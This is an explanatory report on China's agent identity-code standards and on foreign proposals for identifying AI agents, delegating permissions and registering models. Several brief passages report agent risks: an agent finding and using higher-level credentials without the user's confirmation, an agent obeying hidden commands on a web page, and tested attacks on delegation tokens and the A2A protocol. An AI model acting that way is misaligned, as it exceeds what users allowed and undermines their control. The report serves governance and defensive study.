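Agents from different companies often have no common way to identify each other, describe their abilities or exchange requests. The series is meant to provide one, called the Agent Interconnection Protocol (AIP). The China Electronics Standardization Institute led the work under MIIT's guidance. More than 70 companies, universities and institutes took part, and the drafters received over 600 comments and built a prototype to test the main functions, as reported in 证券时报's *智能体互联“国标”发布 将统一身份认证、全程追溯* (2026).

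MIIT explains the contents in *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"!* (2026). The table's last column adds a hypothetical example in which a travel company's booking agent reserves a room through a hotel chain's agent.

| Part | What it specifies | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Architecture | The roles and services, and how they fit together | Places the guest, the two agents and the code issuer in one system |
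| 2. Identity code | How issuers encode, assign and manage codes | Each agent has its own code |
| 3. Identity management | Registration, accounts, credentials and authentication | Each agent proves that its code is genuine |
| 4. Description | How developers describe, publish and update an agent's abilities | The hotel agent's entry shows that it quotes prices and takes bookings |
| 5. Discovery | How agents find one another | The booking agent searches for hotel agents in Chengdu |
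| 6. Interaction | One-to-one, group and mixed exchanges | The two agents settle the dates and price |
| 7. Tool invocation | Processes and data formats for using outside tools | The booking agent calls a payment service |

The architecture in Part 1 has five domains. Users start tasks and receive results in the first, and agents work in the second. A management domain handles identities, credentials and authentication. An interconnection domain stores agents' descriptions, helps agents find each other and routes their messages. The fifth domain gives access to tools and other resources.

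Separating identity management from message routing could protect privacy, because a body that only issues codes does not need to see what agents send each other. But MIIT's explanation does not rule out one organisation running both.

### From application to revocation

An agent gets its code from an identity registration service provider, whose role is similar to that of a company that sells domain names. The table follows the stages the ministry describes.

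| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Application | Someone applies to the provider to register the agent |
| Verification | The provider checks the application |
| Issue | The provider opens an account, assigns a code and issues credentials |
| Description | The agent's entry, with its abilities, becomes available to other agents |
| Mutual authentication | Before two agents interact, each verifies the other's identity |
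| Authorisation | The system grants or refuses access on the basis of the credentials and the result of the check |
| Maintenance | The provider can update, suspend, reactivate or revoke the identity |

MIIT does not explain what the provider checks at the verification stage. The provider would at least need to confirm the applicant's legal identity, as a host does before it files a website. The ministry's explanation doesn't mention checking whether the agent is safe, which would take much more work.

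Mutual authentication matters because anyone can copy an agent's code, just as anyone can copy a website's filing number. In most such systems, the issuer gives each participant a digital certificate that matches a secret key. The hotel agent would send the booking agent a random number, and the booking agent would sign it with its key. The hotel agent would check the signature against the certificate, and then the two would swap roles. A forger who had copied only the code could not produce the signature.

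This proves that the software holds the right key, but not that it behaves as its entry claims or that nobody has stolen the key or altered the agent since registration.

Suspending an agent's credential works only if other agents check its status with the issuer, since the credential itself may look unchanged. A suspended agent can also keep using websites and apps that don't check for a code, which today is nearly all of them.

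### What the code looks like

Part 2 covers the structure, format and coding rules of the identity code, according to the part's entry in a standards catalogue (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Neither the entry nor MIIT's explanation gives the code's length, the meaning of its parts or a sample. An outsider therefore cannot decode an identity code from these descriptions, although outsiders can decode the provider codes in AI-generated files.

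The ministry discloses that the code is hierarchical and that each code belongs to a single agent. Domain names are also hierarchical. A registry controls .cn, a company holds a name under it, and the company creates further names under its own. An agent code might similarly identify the issuer in its first part and the agent in a later part.

Reports of the first codes fit this reading. Xinhua describes officials handing out the first identity code "nodes" at a meeting in July, while Yicai describes codes issued to individual agents. A node is probably a branch of the hierarchy whose holder could assign codes below it.

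The rule of one code per agent does not define what counts as one agent. A company may run a thousand copies of the same software at once, and the rule leaves unclear whether they need one code or a thousand. Designs outside China have the same problem.

### Guidance first, obligation later

The catalogue dates Part 2 to 22 May 2026, and the market regulator presented the whole series at a press conference on 26 June. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) cites a state television report that describes a unified identity framework for all AI agents. Such a framework is the goal, but the series is only guidance for now.

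Zhu Meina, a standards official at the market regulator, said at the press conference that guidance could accommodate several technical approaches and leave companies room for trial and error. Zhu also said the regulator would make the identity code documents mandatory national standards when the time was right. The regulator will first recruit organisations to test the documents and gather feedback, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, a briefing for European companies on Chinese standards. Officials have not given a date for the change or announced a plan to make the other parts of the series, such as those on discovery and interaction, compulsory.

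Under China's Standardization Law, companies may not sell products or provide services that fail a mandatory standard. The regulator may still need a second document alongside a mandatory standard for identity codes. For AI-generated content, the labelling measures created the duty to label and the mandatory standard set the format. Similarly, an identity code standard could set the format while a CAC or MIIT rule specified which agents need a code.

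SESEC warns European companies that all agents operating in China may soon need a code that follows the Chinese standards. Zhu announced nothing that broad. If SESEC is right, a foreign company would have to register with a Chinese issuer before its agent could serve customers in China, much as it needs a local filing before using a mainland server.

### How many agents have codes

By 23 July issuers had given codes to just over 2,000 agents in key industries, according to Yicai. The number of organisations testing the series had also grown. 马 (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, counts 27 in the first group of pilots, from December 2025, and officials put the number of companies at more than 50 by June 2026. (The article's title refers to eight standards, but the official count is seven.)

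The two thousand codes issued by July cover a very small share of China's agents. Yangmei, an industrial platform in Beijing, had alone produced more than 1,200 agents by October, and platforms removed more agents in Shanghai's 2025 campaign than the total number of codes issued by July.

The July figure is the number of codes, and an agent can have a code without being in use. Platforms count whatever their customers have built, which may include abandoned experiments and personas that only chat. Estimates of how many agents are active in China depend heavily on which of these they include, so dividing the number of codes by such an estimate would give a misleadingly precise registration rate.

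The standards institute plans to add standards on auditing agents and on transactions between them. Officials have published the series in English and intend to issue Russian and Arabic versions. They also intend to promote it in Southeast Asia, so they evidently want foreign developers to use it.

### The registration platform

On 4 November 2026, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, the organisers of a forum on agents launched a platform for registering agents' identities and resolving their codes. Resolving a code means looking up the current record behind it, just as the internet's domain name system finds the address behind a name. The platform is meant to let agents from different systems recognise and trust each other, according to 科技日报's *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过”* (2026). The article does not link the platform to GB/Z 185 or name its operator.

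There may be more than one identity code scheme for agents. At a conference in early July, a week after the press conference on GB/Z 185, Han Xia of an MIIT advisory committee still listed the lack of unified identifier protocols among the field's problems, Yicai reported. If several bodies issue codes in different formats, agents will need a way to read each other's codes, and someone will have to decide which issuers to trust.

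In 科技日报's *智能体进入“联网时代”？* (2026), Ao Li, a vice-president of CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, said that links between agents from different companies and platforms were still being technically validated. Ao wanted organisations with public credibility to provide identity management and other shared services. Ao also wanted real uses to establish whether there was demand, how well the agents performed and what the whole arrangement cost.

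### Phones with agents installed

MIIT has moved faster on phones, because phones already need its approval. On 6 November it published a notice on "agent terminals", meaning phones, tablets, wearables and other telecoms devices with an agent installed before sale. According to Xinhua, the main requirements include a risk assessment and better testing before the device may connect to the network, along with controls on permissions, data security and how the agent carries out tasks. A manufacturer that wants to upgrade devices already in use must prepare a plan, have experts assess it and consult others before offering the upgrade.

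Unlike the developer of a filed chatbot, the maker of an agent phone will therefore face an outside review when it updates the product.

The notice also encourages app developers to declare whether they agree to let agents operate their apps. Such access has been contentious since December 2025, when ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released a phone whose Doubao assistant could operate other companies' apps. WeChat soon stopped working normally with it. Declarations would make clear in advance which apps an assistant may use, but large platforms could also refuse every assistant except their own.

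People's Daily Online's *手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026) describes agents preinstalled on phones as needing to be "certified" before they start work, which refers to the device's network approval. The published summaries of the phone rules do not mention the identity code, so the two remain separate for now.

### How the code relates to the filings beneath it

An agent usually runs on somebody's model, inside somebody's app, on behalf of a user, and each of these may already have an identifier. The table shows the identifiers involved when a phone assistant books a room for its owner.

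| Layer | Identifier | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| User | Verified account | The person who gave the instruction |
| Phone | Network access licence | The device and its manufacturer |
| App | ICP filing number, and a launch number if the app calls a filed model | The company that offers the app |
| Model | Generative AI filing number | The company that filed the model |
| Agent | Identity code, if it has one | The agent and whoever registered it |

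Agents that serve the public are therefore still subject to the older system. The phone assistants of Xiaomi, Samsung and Doubao have all completed filing, according to 科技日报's article on Beijing's measures. An agent that only schedules machines inside a factory needs no generative AI filing because it does not serve the public, but it could still have an identity code. The first 2,000 codes went to key industries, so many of them may belong to agents like this.

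The published descriptions do not require an identity code to contain or point to a filing number. The registration platforms that the Opinions propose would hold information on "compliance certifications", which could include the model's filing number. If it were included, someone who started from the agent could find the model's developer in one search. Otherwise, they would have to ask the company that registered the agent.

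A company can replace an agent's underlying model overnight, and the agent may then behave quite differently under the same code. Issuers can update an agent's record, but it is unclear from MIIT's explanation whether a change of model requires an update. An investigator would need to know which model the agent used on the day of the harm, and only the company's logs are likely to show that.

### Who is liable when an agent causes harm

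The Opinions contain no rules on compensation, so Chinese courts have to apply general law. Under Article 48 of the E-Commerce Law, a contract made through an automated system binds the party who used the system. If the booking agent reserves a room in the wrong city and the hotel refuses a refund, the guest would probably owe the hotel the money and would then have to try to recover it from the company behind the agent.

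The guest's chances depend partly on whether the law treats the agent as a service or a product. The producer of a defective product is liable even if it was not careless, whereas a service provider is normally liable only if it was at fault. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that a chatbot is a service in a case that became public in January 2026. The chatbot had given a user wrong information about a college and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was mistaken. The court held that an AI system cannot make promises on its operator's behalf, found the operator not at fault, and ruled against the user.

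That reasoning may not apply to agents. The chatbot's operator never meant it to promise anyone money, but a company that deploys a sales agent means it to make contracts. Article 48 would probably bind the company to an ordinary sale its agent agreed to. If an agent comes installed on a phone, a court could treat it as part of the phone and apply the stricter rule for products.

If the harm is leaked personal data, the victim is in a stronger position, because the Personal Information Protection Law requires a company that handles personal information to prove that it was not at fault.

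Permissions matter in all of these disputes. The company could argue that the agent stayed within its authority if the guest had let it choose what to book, but the defence is much weaker if the agent was supposed to ask first and didn't. The three classes in the Opinions have no direct legal force here, but a court could use them as evidence of what a careful developer would have done.

Proving that the user approved an agent's action may be the hardest part. People's Daily Online quotes a list of ten risks from agents that the China Academy of Industrial Internet, a state research institute, published on 6 November. One risk is that, to finish its task, an agent finds and uses higher-level credentials without the user's confirmation, which leaves no record of approval. An identity code would show which agent did this but not whether the user had agreed. A missing approval record could mean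 either that nobody approved the action or that the company kept poor records.

Responsibility is even harder to assign when one agent calls another. Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told 科技日报 that agents, unlike ordinary apps, learn and change, and may act through other agents. Wu proposes checking agents before they run, auditing their behaviour while they work, and tracing and collecting evidence afterwards. Under the Civil Code, if several parties separately cause the same harm, each pays according to its share of responsibility, or equally if nobody can determine the shares. Poor logs in a chain of agents would often lead to an equal split, which is unfair because a careful company would pay as much as a careless one.

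### The industry pacts

In July 2026, 31 companies including Tencent, Baidu and Meituan signed a self-regulatory pact on how agents handle personal information, as reported in 雷峰网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026).

A broader pact followed at Wuzhen on 4 November. Twenty organisations drafted it, among them CAICT, Tencent, Ant, Alibaba, Douyin, Baidu and the phone makers Huawei, Honor, OPPO and Xiaomi, according to 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026). The China Federation of Internet Societies organised the work, which carries out the Opinions' call for self-regulation. The phone makers' participation matters because they control which agents come installed and which permissions those agents receive.

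The pact has eight measures, covering trust, infrastructure, interoperability, security, governance, users' rights, industrial uses and wider access to the technology. Signatories commit to developing technology and standards for registering agents, resolving their identities, describing their abilities and making protocols compatible. They also commit to monitoring agents as they run and stopping any that behave abnormally. They will try to ensure that models, plug-ins and "skills" (packaged instructions that agents can load) come from reliable sources, and will share information about risks.

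These are useful commitments, but the pact is not legally binding. The signatories have promised to accept supervision by industry bodies and the public. A commentary that DoNews (2026) reposted from the business data company Tianyancha proposes three tests of whether the pact works: whether users know what they have authorised, whether companies keep the key records when agents cooperate, and whether someone can locate and stop a faulty operation. Outsiders could check the first by trying the products, but would need the companies' help with the other two.

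According to the commentary, a combination of components can also fail even when each one works correctly. One agent may pass on an incomplete instruction, or the next may act on the wrong object. A company that tests only its own agent would miss such failures, so the pact's provisions on joint handling of risks may be more valuable than its general promises of safety.

### Objections to the design

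A central issuer that can suspend an agent's identity can cut a company off from every partner that requires one. The company will need a quick way to appeal, but the ministry's explanation describes suspension and reactivation without mentioning appeals. Central lookup also raises the same privacy problem as the state identity service, because whoever resolves the codes could see which agents are dealing with each other.

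The case for central issuers is that companies dealing with strangers need someone to vouch for them. If a company makes up its own code, a hotel's agent cannot tell from the code whether the company exists. A hierarchical code also allows many issuers, so the system need not depend on one organisation. How much this helps depends on who may become an issuer and whether a company can move its agents from one issuer to another.

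Cost is a second objection, particularly for small developers. Wang Xiaoyun, the chief engineer of China Mobile, told the Wuzhen forum that the number of things connected to the network could grow from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions or even trillions, as agents, data, models and skills join people and devices. Issuers can check a few thousand industrial agents one by one, but at that scale they would have to let companies register their own agents in bulk, and the code would be only as reliable as the company's records.

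MIIT argues that common rules will save companies money by letting them reuse standard components instead of building a separate connection for each partner. This should hold once many companies adopt them. Early adopters pay for registration and software changes while few partners can read their codes, which may be why Ao wanted proof of demand before anyone built a business on the system.

The third objection is that developers around the world already use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect agents to tools and Agent2Agent (A2A) to connect agents to each other. MIIT answers that neither has consensus support or fully meets the industry's needs. But a Chinese company that sells abroad may have to support both the foreign protocols and AIP, and a foreign agent with no Chinese code could be shut out of Chinese services if the code becomes mandatory.

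The ministry does not seem to expect AIP to replace the others soon. In the autumn it consulted on planned industry standards, including security requirements for applications that use MCP, according to 雷达财经's *AI智能体标准立项，安全治理从模型走向接口协议* (2026). Regulators would have little reason to write such requirements if they thought Chinese companies were about to abandon MCP. An agent could also keep using a foreign protocol for its messages and add a Chinese identity code. The state could then require the code without forcing developers to rebuild everything else.

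## Proposals elsewhere for identifying AI models and agents

One number can identify both a website's address and its operator. An AI model is a file of learned values, called weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it, train it further and run it on as many machines as they can afford. An agent built on the model can also start other agents. Kimi's filing number can be used to trace the service to Moonshot, but not to tell one user's session from another's, or an altered copy of the model from the original.

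Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that a credential proving what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, because the same weights can give different outputs for the same input. They add that nobody can ensure an agent exists only once unless its identity depends on a particular piece of hardware.

### Five things to identify

Researchers outside China have proposed identifiers for several different things, and each helps to trace a different harm.

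| Identifier | What it picks out | Harm it helps to trace |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the model | A flaw in several of its models, such as poisoned training data |
| Model | One set of trained weights, wherever it runs | A dangerous ability in many apps that use the same model |
| Version | The weights, instructions and tools in use at a given time | Wrong medical advice that began after an update |
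| Running instance | One session or task, with its own history | An agent that obeyed hidden commands on a web page |
| User | The person or company the agent acts for | Deliberate fraud |

A developer can identify an exact version of a model by publishing a hash of its weights. But a retrained copy has a different hash that shows no link to the original, so an investigator needs a separate record of where the copy came from.

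Many companies cannot tell their own agents apart. According to industry figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the passwords that software uses to log in to other software. If ten agents share a key and one of them deletes a database, the log shows which key was used but not which agent used it.

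### An ID for each running agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one run of an agent. The ID contains a unique string and a set of attributes. In the simplest version, the string is a code for the system and a code for the instance, separated by a colon. The attributes could include the developer's description of the system, a list of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that the instance started or that started it.

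The company running the system would issue a new ID when a user opens a new chat or asks for an answer again, because the two conversations can develop differently. It would keep the old ID when a user reloads a saved conversation. If the company changed the underlying model, the system's part of the ID would change. A retrained system would get its own code, with a link to the original.

The links between agents are most useful when a person tries to hide behind several of them. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to run telephone scams, and it starts several other agents, perhaps at different AI companies. The phone company records the calling agent's ID with each call. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the AI companies and follow the links back to the first agent and its user.

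Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably also trace the calls through IP addresses, so the IDs would only save time here. A careful scammer could break the chain by copying text into a new session by hand, or by running the agents on a private machine, where no company issues IDs.

A shop that receives an agent's ID needs to know that nobody altered it on the way, that the named issuer wrote it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Encryption and digital signatures can address these needs, but they cannot show whether the issuer deserves trust. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. An economist found in 2009 that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without.

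The 2025 paper also proposes "identity binding", which means connecting agents to legally responsible people or companies. It compares this to car number plates, which link a car to its driver through a registry. The person's or company's name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it only when someone has a good reason to ask, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

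*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an identity card with separate signatures for an agent's developer, code, operator and setting. An attacker who took over the operator's computers could not pass the agent off as another developer's. The design is still on paper, with no performance tests yet.

### Registries without a state

Some agent registries already exist outside any government. ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, gives each registered agent a token that points to a description of the agent. *Web3 × AI Agents*, a survey by Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025, updated this year), reports 530,266 registrations across 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026. China's issuers had assigned just over 2,000 codes by July.

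The comparison makes the blockchain look better than it should, because anyone with an account can register an agent there, and an entry does not show that the agent is active or that anybody has checked who owns it. Chinese issuers check each application. Still, the blockchain figure shows how fast registration can grow when nobody has to approve it.

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a single global registry in which competing companies would enrol agents, much as competing companies sell domain names. Each agent would get a permanent number that contains no information about its owner. At the highest levels of assurance, each identity would need its own physical security chip or token, so a fraudster who wanted a thousand identities would need a thousand devices. Software without such hardware could still register at a lower, clearly marked level.

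Nobody in Drake's system could revoke an identity, whereas a Chinese issuer can. This would protect an honest company from being cut off, but a fraudulent agent would keep its valid number, and each shop would have to decide for itself whom to refuse. The proposal is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, and the IETF has not adopted it. Drake works for 1id.com, a service that implements the design.

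### Permission to act for a user

An ID does not show whether an agent has its user's permission. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, build that permission on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". Their design uses three tokens, which are small signed files:

- The user's ID token comes from the login provider and identifies the person.
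- The agent's ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- The delegation token, which the user signs, contains references to the other two, the agent's permissions and an expiry date.

Before selling a ticket, a travel site that trusts the login provider can check whether it is dealing with an agent, whom the agent represents and what the agent may buy. The site can refuse any order that exceeds the agent's permissions, even if someone has tricked the agent into placing it.

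Permissions are harder to write than to sign, because a user might tell an agent not to reveal "sensitive data" and the agent may interpret that phrase differently in different situations. South and colleagues therefore want an AI system to translate the instruction into exact rules, such as a list of folders, for the user to correct and approve. They also warn against asking for approval too often, because people start to click "yes" without reading.

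The login provider in this design can become a central party able to track where people use their tokens, the same privacy problem as with China's state identity service. South and colleagues suggest an alternative, "verifiable credentials", which users hold themselves and can use to show a site only the facts it needs. These would take more work to deploy than the login standards, for which developers already have well-tested software.

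### A signed delegation, step by step

Permissions get more complicated when one agent passes work to another. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the OpenID Connect login standard, requires that no party pass on more permission than it holds and that the service at the end check every handoff in the chain.

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, develops these ideas in detail as the Agent Identity Protocol, which is unrelated to the Chinese protocol with the same abbreviation. An agent signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A long-lived agent has a name based on a web domain, where its operator publishes the public key. A short-lived agent uses the public key itself as its name.

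In Prakash's example, a user asks a coordinating agent to research a subject, and that agent passes the search to a specialist.

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish | The specialist's operator | Puts the specialist's public key on its website |
| 2. Authorise | The user's system | Signs a token that allows searching and email, a budget of 500 cents and up to three delegations, for 30 minutes |
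| 3. Delegate | The coordinating agent | Adds a signed entry that names the specialist, allows only searching, cuts the budget to 100 cents and gives the purpose |
| 4. Check | The search server | Looks up the first signer's public key, checks every signature, the permissions and the expiry time, then returns results |
| 5. Report | The specialist | Adds a signed entry with a hash of the result and the cost, 3 cents |

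Each holder of the token can add restrictions but cannot erase earlier ones. If the specialist tried to send an email, the server would refuse, because the entry from step 3 allows only searching. If the coordinating agent had tried to raise the budget to 600 cents, the check would also have failed. Afterwards, one file shows who authorised the work, who passed it on and why.

The server does not track what the agent has already spent, so an agent could present the same token several times within the 30 minutes and exceed the 100-cent budget. The software running the agents has to keep the total. The report in step 5 is also the specialist's own account unless another party checks and signs it.

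The chain also ends at a domain name or a key. A domain may lead to a company, but the protocol does not verify legal identity, and a key alone does not identify anyone. Someone who hijacks the domain could replace the published key. Prakash argues that the signature on the identity document would expose this, but the document itself supplies the key for checking that signature, and a shop dealing with the agent for the first time would have no older key to compare it with.

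### What the tests found

Prakash ran 600 simulated attacks, 100 of each of six types, and the protocol rejected them all. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the types but missed agents that delegated more often than allowed and agents that left the purpose blank.

The perfect score shows that the software enforces its own rules, but it is weak evidence that the protocol would stop real attackers. An ordinary token has no field for a delegation limit or a purpose, so it could not have caught those two attacks. A dishonest agent could also pass the purpose check by entering any words. The protocol does not stop an agent from misusing a permission it has.

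The speed results are more useful. In a test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to a job that took about 2,749 milliseconds, an increase of 0.086%. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token. The test consisted of ten runs on one computer, so delays on a real network could be longer, but the model takes so much longer to respond that checking signatures should rarely be the main source of delay.

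### Gaps in the common protocols

MCP and A2A, the common protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other, were not designed to establish who is responsible for an agent. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic of about 2,000 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. None of them required authentication. That result may be out of date because MCP now includes a login standard, but servers don't have to use it.

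Under the A2A protocol, an agent presents an "agent card" that lists its name, skills and address. The operator writes the card, and signing it is optional. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) identifies 11 weaknesses in version 1.0.0 of the protocol. The protocol does not verify that an agent has the skills on its card. Each agent also checks only the agent that contacted it directly, so the identity of whoever started the job is not passed along the chain.

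Lotfi and colleagues used a language model to turn the protocol's text into a formal map of its states and steps, then searched the map for possible attacks. Expert review confirmed 73.3% of the candidates as real weaknesses, which fits 11 out of 15. The 11 remain even if everyone follows the rules and turns on every optional safeguard, so better software alone will not remove them. The team reported the two most serious to the protocol's maintainers and is working with them on changes.

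The protocols also leave record-keeping to the companies that use them. According to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026), neither defines a log that would reveal tampering, or a procedure for admitting an agent to a group and removing it. An investigator may therefore find that an agent had a valid ID but that nobody kept a reliable record of what it did.

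### Proving that someone is human

Personhood credentials verify the user instead of the agent, letting people prove to a website that they are human without giving their names. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues set two requirements in *Personhood credentials* (2024). An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and it must be impossible to trace where the person uses it, even if the issuer and the websites combine their records.

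For example, a government might offer a credential to everyone with a tax number, to be stored on their phones. When a website asks for proof, the phone would produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It would also produce a pseudonym that stays the same whenever the person returns to that website but is different on every other site.

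A site could then allow one account per person, or ban someone permanently, without knowing who they are. China's state identity service, by contrast, can link credentials to their holders. Adler and colleagues cite the Chinese proposal, then still a draft, as an example of the intrusive checks that governments may adopt if they have no alternative that protects privacy.

People could also use a personhood credential to vouch for an agent. A marketplace would learn that a real person is behind a shopping assistant and could suspend that person's right to send agents if the assistant caused trouble. One person running fifty agents could not pass them off as fifty independent buyers.

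The weak point is that people can lend or sell credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" on sites that let one credential open many accounts. People would prove their humanity there and hand the accounts to machines. Regular renewal would help, but it makes the credential more of a nuisance. People without the necessary documents could also lose access to services.

### Registration laws outside China

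Western registration laws cover companies, powerful models or risky uses, and none yet gives ordinary AI agents an identifying number. The EU's AI Act will create a public database of high-risk systems in fields such as hiring, credit and education. Before selling such a system, a provider must register itself and the system, giving the system's trade name, purpose and any other reference needed to trace it. Public authorities must register their use of these systems. Entries about policing, migration and border control go in a non-public section.

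Amendments in 2026 postponed the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the EU's AI Act until 2 December 2027, so the EU database does not yet work as a general register. Even after that date, an assistant that buys shoes would not normally appear in it, because shopping is not on the Act's list. China requires filings for services that could influence public opinion, which include many chatbots that the EU database will leave out.

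The EU's AI Act comes closer to registering models themselves. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model qualifies as posing "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. The list identifies each model and its provider, but not the copies in use.

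Some American researchers have proposed something similar. In a 2023 article for the Carnegie Endowment, the law professor Gillian Hadfield and two co-authors called for national registries of large models, so that governments would know which models existed and who was responsible for them. An order by President Biden that year required companies to report on training runs that used more than 10²⁶ calculations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

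New York will instead register developers under its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Registration has already opened. The law applies only to the few companies that train the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Regulators will be able to contact the company behind a model, but the register will not identify individual agents, such as one that has cheated a shop.

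US work on agent identity is at the standards stage. In their April 2026 review, Otsuka and colleagues found no federal law on agent identity. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published a concept paper that listed five areas of work but gave companies no instructions, and its AI centre had started an initiative on agent standards in February. The Internet Engineering Task Force had received several drafts on agent identity, including one that ties an agent's identity to its owner's. These standards would be voluntary, as China's agent code is for now.

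### An agent that defrauds a shop

Suppose an unknown agent uses stolen card details to buy 10,000 yuan of digital gift cards from an online shop. The cardholder disputes the payment, and the shop loses the money. There is no delivery address, and the payment record leads only to the cardholder. So few agents have either kind of identifier today that no shop could rely on one.

The table compares a Chinese-style code with a personhood credential, assuming that the agent presented one of them before it bought the cards.

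| Who is looking | Chinese-style code | Personhood credential |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | The agent and whoever registered it | Proof that a real person is behind the agent, and a pseudonym for this shop |
| The issuer | The registrant's details and possibly each lookup | Who holds a credential, but not where they use it |
| Other shops | The same code, so they can warn each other | Different pseudonyms, with nothing to connect them |
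| The police | The registrant, then the user through its logs | Nothing from the credential itself |

The code would probably lead the shop to a company that offers shopping assistants to many customers. The shop could complain to that company or sue it to learn the customer's name, and the police could ask for the customer's account and phone number. The issuer could suspend the code, but if all the company's assistants shared one code, honest customers' assistants would lose it too.

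Like the older Chinese identifiers, this trace fails when it reaches a shell company, a borrowed account or an expired log. Someone who steals an agent's secret key can also present the agent's code, and the trace then leads to an innocent company.

With the credential, the shop could ban the pseudonym at once, and the fraudster could not use the same credential to return under a new name. If the shop accepted credentials from three issuers, one person would have at most three attempts there, or 300 across a hundred shops with the same policy. Without a limit, a person with a thousand fake accounts could try a thousand times at each shop.

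But the shop would not get its money back. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a victim has to identify the person behind an agent to sue, and that a personhood credential alone does not make this possible. The police would have to work from other evidence, such as the IP address. The fraudster could also move on to another shop, which would see only a new customer.

A trusted intermediary could combine parts of both. The shop would see a pseudonym, and the intermediary would hold the name and release it under a court order. Most of the protection depends on who may ask for a name and under what conditions, which Chan and colleagues leave open. The intermediary's records would also be a target for theft. A personhood credential avoids this danger because it leaves no record of where each person has used it.

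A delegation token would help if the agent instead belonged to an honest customer and a criminal had taken control of it. If the customer had allowed the agent to buy only groceries, the shop could have refused to sell the gift cards. If the shop sold them anyway, the customer could use the token to show that the agent had no permission to buy them.

### Whether to allow unidentified agents

The main argument for requiring identification is that one person can pose as thousands, which security researchers call a Sybil attack, and agents make this easier. Chan and colleagues cite a man who generated songs with AI, streamed them from fake accounts, and took millions of dollars from Spotify and other services. They also argue that people will trade more readily with an agent if somebody can be held responsible for it, and that identifying the user makes it easier to prove who entered into a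 contract.

Anonymity also protects people who have done nothing wrong, such as someone using an agent to contact a journalist about an employer's crimes or to look for help in leaving a violent partner. An ID that follows an agent from site to site could work like a tracking cookie. A personal assistant that runs for years would leave a detailed record of its owner's life, which advertisers could use to target the owner and a government could demand.

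Compulsory IDs would also be harder on people who run their own agents than on customers of large companies, which can issue IDs automatically. Chan and colleagues suggest a free service for issuing IDs, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites security certificates without paperwork. They would ask for IDs mainly where an agent moves large sums or contacts people, and would let agents without IDs use services, perhaps with limits on how much they can do.

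Even a voluntary system puts pressure on people who don't join. Adler and colleagues expect people with trustworthy agents to identify them, which would make the remaining agents look suspicious. Shops might then refuse unidentified agents even if no law required it. This worries defenders of anonymity less if people can provide a personhood credential instead of a name.

A ban on unidentified agents also requires some way to recognise an agent that hides what it is. Websites have relied on puzzles and on patterns in how people use a page, but AI systems are increasingly able to solve the puzzles and imitate the patterns. A site that cannot tell an agent from a person can exclude unidentified agents only by making everyone identify themselves or prove that they are human. The ban would then end anonymous access for people as well, unless they had a credential that kept their names private.

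Limits on particular actions avoid much of this problem because they apply to people and agents alike. A shop could sell to anyone whose payment cannot be reversed, and ask for a verified identity only before delivering gift cards bought with a payment that the cardholder can still dispute.
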